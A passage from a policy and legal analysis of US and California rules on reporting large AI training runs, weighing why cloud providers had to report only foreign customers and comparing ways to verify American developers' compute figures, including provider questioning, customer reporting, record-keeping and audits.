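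| US provider reports an American customer's run | Probably allowed | Not allowed without a foreign interest |
| US provider cuts off a foreign reseller that does not report | Not allowed | Allowed if it helps to counter the cyber emergency |

The DPA could probably have supported all the reports. The order needed IEEPA because section 4.2(c) also told Commerce to make providers cut off foreign resellers that did not report, and a power to collect information does not include a power to close accounts. IEEPA was a sensible choice for foreign customers, but it did not prevent the drafters from using the DPA for American ones.

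A cloud company could have objected to a DPA report on its American customers by arguing that Commerce already had the developer's own report. The act's power applies only where no agency has adequate and authoritative data. Commerce could have replied that a developer's unchecked statement about itself is not authoritative. The company might also have relied on the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, to protect its customers' records.

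BIS's surveys regularly ask about supply chains, and a cloud company is an important supplier to any developer without its own servers. If the government wants to know who can produce large models, it has good reason to ask who has reserved the machines. A cloud provider's most natural objection would be that a list of its customers has little to do with national defense, but this is no stronger than the objection to collecting safety test results, which the drafters were willing to risk.

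The order's drafters may still have preferred not to take a second legal risk. Lawyers who doubted that the Defense Production Act (DPA) allowed the government to make developers report on themselves had a reason not to also make cloud companies report on their American customers. This would explain well why the order lacks that second requirement, but no published document shows that anyone gave such advice.

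### A different threat in view

The drafters may also have had different dangers in mind. The developer report mostly concerns what a model can do and whether someone could steal it, while the provider report mostly concerns who the customer is.

The information that each duty required supports this explanation. Test results for biological weapons help officials judge a model, whereas payment details and IP addresses help investigators find a person. In its introduction to the January proposal, Commerce complains that foreign resellers may not know their own customers, which makes it harder to identify hackers through legal process. The distinction is incomplete, because the draft regulation would also have required providers to report how foreign customers protected their model weights.

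The government's reach also matters. If an American developer says nothing, officials can subpoena it or inspect its offices. They can do much less about a developer in a country that does not cooperate, so they ask the American company that rents it the servers. On this view, the provider's report was meant to replace a developer's report that the government might never get, not to confirm one.

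This explanation fits the two proposals better than the order, under which the Canadian company's run could have led to two reports. If the White House had wanted only one report, from whichever party was easier to reach, it could have limited the developer duty to American companies in the order, as BIS did almost a year later.

A difference in threats also doesn't fully justify drafting the two duties differently. An American developer can conceal a run, understate its size or train a model that hackers later steal. The government's legal powers over the developer help only if officials have a reason to use them, and a report from the cloud provider could have given them one.

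### An existing rulemaking

The January 2024 proposal took its title, much of its vocabulary and its public docket from Commerce's work on the 2021 order. Anyone commenting on AI training runs had to submit the comment to that docket, DOC-2021-0007.

This was convenient because Commerce had only 90 days for the provider report, which is hardly enough time to write a new system of customer identification. It had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to propose the identity checks by foreign resellers, but it included them in its January proposal, most likely because it already had much of a draft.

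Commerce explained that it would require identity checks only for foreign customers because the 2021 order addressed threats from foreign hackers. Commerce did not claim that American customers were harmless or that checking them would cost too much. The training-run report used the same definition of a foreign person, so the limit to foreign customers carried over to AI without requiring a separate decision.

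BIS also added the developer report to an existing program, its industrial-base surveys. It placed the requirement in the regulations for those surveys and planned to collect the answers under an approval it already held for them. Each duty thus became part of a program with its own purpose, forms and penalties.

This is the best explanation of the wording, but it doesn't explain why the White House chose these two programs. Commerce could have used its survey power to ask cloud companies about American customers just as quickly, since it sent AI developers a mandatory survey within the same 90 days.

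### The cost to industry

Cost is a weak explanation for leaving American customers out. The cloud industry complained about it, and most of those who commented in 2021 told Commerce that identity checks would be a burden. But Commerce estimated that checking new accounts would cost all providers together between about $78,000 and $72 million a year, and updating their identification programs between about $97,000 and $73 million. The higher figures assume the upper count of 1,837 providers, which is almost certainly far too high.

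But these costs come from identifying customers, and very few American customers would have trained a model above the threshold. Suppose that 15 companies, the most that BIS thought its thresholds would cover, had each trained four large models a year on rented servers. Providers would have filed 60 more reports a year. At Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes per report and $118 per hour for a manager's time, these would have cost $2,360. Even if each report had taken two working days, the total would have been 960 hours, compared with the 5,000 hours a year that BIS was prepared to ask for the developer and cluster reports. Those 960 hours would have cost about $113,000, less than renting 25,000 chips for three hours at $2 per chip per hour.

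The providers would not have needed many more identity checks either, because the January proposal already required them to find out whether each customer was American.

Some commenters in 2021 worried more about losing business, because they expected the threat of special measures to drive foreign customers to cloud companies based abroad. That was a reason to be lenient with foreign customers, so it cannot explain why the drafters left out American ones. Commerce also reported that commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers. Their comments were about hackers, and some may have come from groups that wanted better access to the names behind websites. Still, the comments do not suggest that the public had pressed Commerce to look only at foreigners.

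Blue and Shankar argued in May 2024 that unclear guidance on both duties would burden companies. Commerce had already published the provider proposal by then, so their criticism is not evidence of why Commerce drafted it that way.

### The broader plan reported in September 2023

A news report suggests that the White House may have considered covering American customers too. Thirty-eight days before President Biden signed the order, Matsakis (2023) wrote in the Semafor article *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* that the planned order would make cloud companies disclose when "a customer" bought more than a certain amount of computing power. She cited unnamed people familiar with the order and noted that the text could still change. The White House declined to comment.

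Like section 4.2(c), the plan would have directed Commerce to write rules for cloud companies. If the sources described it accurately, someone narrowed it to foreign customers in the last five weeks. That would mean the drafters considered requiring reports on American customers and decided against it, rather than simply carrying the limit over from the 2021 order.

However, the article does not quote a draft. Matsakis wrote that the rule was meant to reveal threats "particularly" from foreign countries, and her main example was a company in the Middle East that used Amazon's cloud. The sources may have said "customer" when they meant "foreign customer", or the draft may not have settled the point. She also gave an example in which Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had to report a promising start-up that was building a competitor to ChatGPT. This example would have been an important clue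 if an official had given it, but it appears in a part of the article where Matsakis gives her own opinion.

Other outlets added no evidence. *White House Eyes AI Customer Disclosure Requirements* (Keeton, 2023) summarized the article for Bloomberg Law, and *Cloud Computing Providers May Be Forced To Disclose AI Users*, in the trade publication CRN, also relied on it. CRN quoted an executive at an IT services company who called the idea a "knee-jerk reaction" and wanted Congress and the technology industry to discuss it first.

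The article provides some evidence that the cloud industry was not united against such reports. Microsoft had proposed "know your customer" rules for AI in a policy document, though it admitted that the details of who should collect the data were unsettled. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, supported similar rules.

The article also suggests reasons for narrowing the plan that have little to do with cost. Some critics feared that the reports could amount to surveillance, a concern that would have been greater for American customers. Matsakis worried that cloud companies would have to spy on customers they also compete with. The article does not show whether either concern influenced the White House.

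### Whether anyone meant to compare the reports

If the drafters had wanted to check developers' reports against cloud providers' reports, they would have had good reason to require providers to report on American customers too. Section 4.2 mentions no such comparison. It uses the word "verify" about the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, not about the accuracy of reports.

When Commerce explained the training-run report in January 2024, it discussed the customer's identity, the technical conditions and possible warning signs, but not how the report would relate to what developers submitted. In September, BIS did not mention provider reports, although it had proposed them less than eight months earlier. It asked for comments on the schedule, data storage and the thresholds, but not on how to detect a false report.

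Officials probably did not design the two duties as a check on each other. Agencies normally use the introduction to a proposed rule to defend its benefits, and a way to catch dishonest developers would have been an obvious benefit to claim, but officials did not mention this one. They might still have planned to compare the reports without announcing it.

The two definitions fit together almost perfectly, so BIS may have intended developers to report American runs and providers to report foreign ones. BIS certainly knew the January text, because the two proposals define a training run in almost the same words and the September regulation defines "knowledge", a central term in January, without using it anywhere else. But the September definition of a covered U.S. person also closely follows a formula that presidents have long used in sanctions orders. BIS may have borrowed this wording only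 to limit an industrial survey to American companies. If so, the gap for the Cayman Islands company in California was probably an accident too.

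## Ways to obtain a second report on US developers' runs

A second report on a US developer's training run would have to come mainly from the cloud provider. BIS could question the provider, or the government could require it to report its large customers or keep records that officials can request. An outside auditor could also compare the provider's bills with the developer's figures.

The American company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from August 1 to November 20 can serve as a test case. Suppose it rents 52,000 chips for those 112 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental costs about $280 million.

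### Questioning the provider

BIS could have taken this route under the proposal it had already written. In May, it could have asked the company to name every cloud provider it would use. After training ended, BIS could have asked each provider how many chips the company rented, for how long, and how heavily it used them. The DPA's power to collect information would have covered both requests.

Suppose the company understates the run and reports 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The rented chips could have performed at most 5.0 × 10^26, so the company's figure implies a utilization of 22 percent. That is oddly low, but it doesn't prove that the report is false. If the provider measured 40 percent, the company has to explain another 9 × 10^25 operations.

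Heim and colleagues list several sources for such a measurement, including power consumption, data traffic between machines, and counters on the chips that record executed instructions. They warn that even a measured total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have done other work on the same chips. The customer could claim that the operations missing from its report went into failed experiments or several smaller models. BIS would then know what to ask about, but it would still have to ask for evidence of those experiments or models.

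Providers may delete detailed usage data once they have no business or legal reason to keep it. BIS should therefore also write to the provider in May and ask it to preserve the data.

This option would take little work, since at most 15 companies are above the thresholds and BIS would send perhaps a few dozen letters a year. Its main weakness is that it relies on the developer's own answers. A developer that never notified BIS would get no questions, and one that used two providers could name only one. BIS could instead ask the owner of every reported cluster about its largest tenants, but this would miss clusters below the reporting threshold, such as one with 52,000 of these chips.

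Heim and colleagues also doubt that the DPA suits permanent oversight. They think it lets the government collect information for industrial-base assessments but does not establish ongoing channels for verification. This is a stronger objection to a standing duty to report than to occasional letters about particular runs.

### Reporting every large customer

If providers had to report every customer above a threshold, the government would not depend on what developers chose to disclose. Researchers proposed checks on customers of any nationality in the month President Biden signed the order, but their plan would not have required providers to report everyone above the threshold.

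Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers verify the identity and owners of any customer whose compute use reached a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time. Providers would track each customer's total use so that they could begin the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

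The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs included being on a US sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, receiving funding from an unclear source, and requesting far more compute than the leading models required. An American developer with known investors would match only the last sign, and only if its run was exceptionally large. The government would probably still have received only one report on the run in the example.

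In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS that December, Heim and Egan (2023) described the order's provider and developer reports as together forming the basis of such a scheme. They did not ask BIS to extend the provider report to American customers.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers also identify and keep records on domestic customers at the frontier of AI development, and that the government use this information to check developers' reports. Section 4.2 of the order doesn't provide for such a check. They left open how much information the government would routinely receive, and suggested that providers might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

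They also described a check that needs no provider report, in which a provider could refuse to supply the machines until the customer proved it had notified the government. In the example, the company would show its provider the notice it e-mailed to BIS on April 15. A developer could then hide a whole run only by deceiving its provider or getting its help, but it could still understate the number of operations.

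Reports on American runs above 10^26 operations would be few and cheap. SIIA (2024), in its comment on the January proposal, warned of costs of $2.5 billion a year, but that estimate is for a program that checks every foreign customer, including those who rent a single server. SIIA applied the share of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks, about 5.2 percent, to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion.

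A more serious problem is that developers could split their runs among providers. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below a threshold set just above current models. Their argument holds for a run of 10^27 operations, but three providers would be enough for the run in the example. The developer could train on one provider's chips for five weeks, move the weights to the next provider and continue.

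One remedy is to have providers report unusually fast rentals as well as large totals. They could also tell each other about shared customers, but antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which would let providers discover, without showing each other their full customer lists, that a customer near the threshold also rents heavily elsewhere. A simpler option is for each provider to report rentals somewhat below the threshold to Commerce, which could add them up.

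### Keeping records for officials who ask

In 2024, California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill with a milder duty. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing resources to train a "covered model". A newly trained model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

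The operator would have recorded the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and assessed whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have kept these records for seven years and given them to the state's Attorney General on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Such records would have helped confirm who rented the machines and for what stated purpose. They would have been less useful for checking the size of a run, because the bill did not expressly require operators to record the number of chips or operations. The bill also used the order's capacity threshold for clusters, so a cluster of 52,000 chips like those in the example would have fallen below it.

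The penalties were low for an industry with contracts of this size. An operator risked up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

Keeping records costs providers little, since they already need most of the information for billing. It also means they don't routinely send the government reports on their customers. But officials need a reason to ask for the records. Heim and colleagues compare the approach to selective tax audits and suggest that officials could act on credible evidence that someone had trained a sophisticated model. The release of a powerful model that nobody had reported would be such evidence. If a developer used such a model only internally, officials might never have a reason to ask.

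Random checks would partly solve this. If officials checked a quarter of all reported runs, a developer that misreported four runs would have a 68 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. But random checks could catch an unreported run only if officials drew from a list supplied by someone other than the developer. Cloud providers would have to disclose at least the names of their large customers, which would bring back much of the reporting this option was meant to avoid.

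### Sending in an auditor

An auditor could compare the two sets of figures without giving the government either company's records. The developer would instruct its provider to send invoices and usage data directly to the auditor, who would tell BIS only whether they were consistent with the developer's report. Financial auditors similarly ask a bank to confirm a client's balance instead of relying on the client's copy of the statement.

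SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the auditor unredacted materials. The audit would have covered the developer's safety obligations. The bill did not require auditors to obtain a provider's billing records, but the audit would have been a natural place to add a comparison with those records.

An auditor would cost more than a letter from BIS, though probably very little compared with a $280 million rental. One objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but BIS could choose the auditor itself. The developer could also conceal one of its providers, though an auditor with access to the company's accounts would probably notice payments of this size. Payment in cloud credits would be harder to spot, but the company should still have recorded the credits when it received them.

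An audit is best for finding false figures. It does not help with a developer that stays outside the scheme, so a report on every large customer is better for finding missing figures.

### The Stored Communications Act

SIIA argued that the January proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose about their customers. A customer's name, address, telephone number and means of payment are "basic subscriber information" under the Act. According to SIIA, the government can obtain this information only through legal process, such as a subpoena, and a Commerce rule cannot override a statute.

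SIIA made the argument about foreign customers, but the Act protects customers regardless of nationality. The argument would therefore apply at least as strongly to reports on American developers, who may also have constitutional protections that foreign companies abroad lack.

The Act restricts some of the four options more than others. It lets the government obtain basic subscriber information with an administrative subpoena authorized by federal statute, and the DPA authorizes subpoenas. This information includes the length and type of service, which might cover the dates of a rental and the kind of chips. It probably doesn't include measurements of how heavily a customer used the chips, so BIS would need a court order or the customer's consent to obtain them.

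| Option | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| BIS questions the provider | Subpoena for basic information; court order or consent for measured use |
| Provider reports every large customer | Doubtful without consent or a new statute |
| Provider releases records on request | Same as when BIS questions the provider |
| Auditor compares the records | Mostly unaffected, because the Act lets providers give such records to private parties |

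SIIA considered none of the Act's exceptions relevant. It may have dismissed consent too quickly, at least for American developers. They would already be answering BIS's questions, and BIS could ask them to authorize their providers to confirm the answers. A developer could refuse, but BIS would then know to look more closely at that developer. If BIS made consent compulsory, a court might not accept it as real consent. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that expressly requires the reports.

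SIIA also argued that logging customers' IP addresses for the government would amount to using a "pen register" (a device that records whom someone communicates with), which requires a court order. This objection matters less for American developers, because a report meant to confirm the size of a declared run doesn't have to include IP addresses.

### Trade secrets and the provider's view

Competitors who know how many chips a developer rents, and when, can infer how large its next model will be and roughly when to expect it. The DPA's confidentiality rule would protect this information once BIS had it. The greater risk may be that cloud providers that build their own models could learn more about their rivals if they had to measure customers' workloads more closely.

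Like other trade associations, SIIA told Commerce that providers cannot see their customers' training practices, but it added that they normally can see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Those two facts are most of what BIS would need to check the size of a run. The provider's limited view is a good reason not to ask it about safety tests or training data, but BIS could still reasonably ask about chips and dates.

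Actual use is harder to measure because some customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they control all the software. The provider still controls the network and can monitor power consumption, but it may not have access to the counters on the chips. Power consumption does not rise in simple proportion to the work done, so an estimate based on it would be rougher.

A customer could also disguise training as something else, for example by changing how its machines exchange data, but Heim and colleagues point out that this makes training less efficient. On a $280 million rental, a 10 percent loss of efficiency would cost $28 million, far more than the $10,000 fine for withholding a developer report.

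In the longer run, developers might be able to prove particular facts about a workload without revealing their code or data. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, have a protected area that can certify what ran inside it. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques for verifying AI workloads in practice.

### Providers that invest in their customers

Each of these options depends on the provider having little reason to help the developer mislead the government. That was doubtful in 2024 for partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, where Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into these partnerships that January, but it concerned competition, not reporting.

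A cloud provider's records are useful even if it has invested in the developer. To support a false report about a $280 million rental, the provider would have to alter invoices, usage logs and probably its own accounts, which other auditors examine. Many employees would know, and any of them could report it. An estimate of operations is much easier to understate, since the provider can assume a lower utilization. BIS should therefore ask such a provider for the underlying records and calculate the total itself.

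Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. If a developer rents from several providers, officials could also start with one that has not invested in it. A provider that competes with the developer has the opposite bias to an investor and might be glad to expose a false report.

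### Developers with their own machines

None of the four options produces a second source if the developer owns its machines, because there is no provider for BIS to question and no customer to report. *SB 1047* required records only when "a customer" used a cluster. An auditor might well find errors in the developer's logs but could not compare those logs with a provider's.

Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might also monitor and keep records of their own internal computing. Heim and colleagues wanted to stop companies from escaping oversight by calling their use internal. Recording internal use would close a loophole in the duty to keep records, but the records would still come from the company being examined.

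For these developers, Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblowers. They also mention a registry of chip sales, which could help show how many chips a company owned, though not what it did with them.

Strict rules for rented servers could widen this gap. SIIA warned that foreign customers might respond to the January proposal by moving to their own machines. An American developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single rental could do the same, and one with something to hide would have more reason to.

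### The law in December 2026

Neither the main federal order on frontier AI nor California's current frontier AI law requires cloud providers to report an American customer's training run. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, sets up a voluntary framework. Developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations.

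The order creates no reporting duty for cloud providers. If a developer takes part, officials can test its model themselves and get independent evidence of what it can do. They learn more about the model's capabilities than a provider could tell them, but testing does not confirm where the developer trained the model or how many operations the training used.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 does not include the customer-record duty from SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates developers.

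BIS could still question developers and their providers on its own initiative, because the DPA's information power never depended on Executive Order 14110. But Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, including this power. The 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that do not expire, and the information power is not among them. The 2026 edition gives September 30, 2026, as the latest expiry date.

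The evidence that the power survived that date is indirect. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes spending under the act in late October, but agencies may be able to pay out money they committed before an expiry date. A November 16 notice on Newsroom America is more relevant because it announces a BIS survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). BIS has long used the information power for such surveys, so Congress may well have renewed it, although BIS could also run a voluntary survey without it.

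The act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, a cloud provider could presumably decline to answer BIS's questions about a customer until Congress restored the power.
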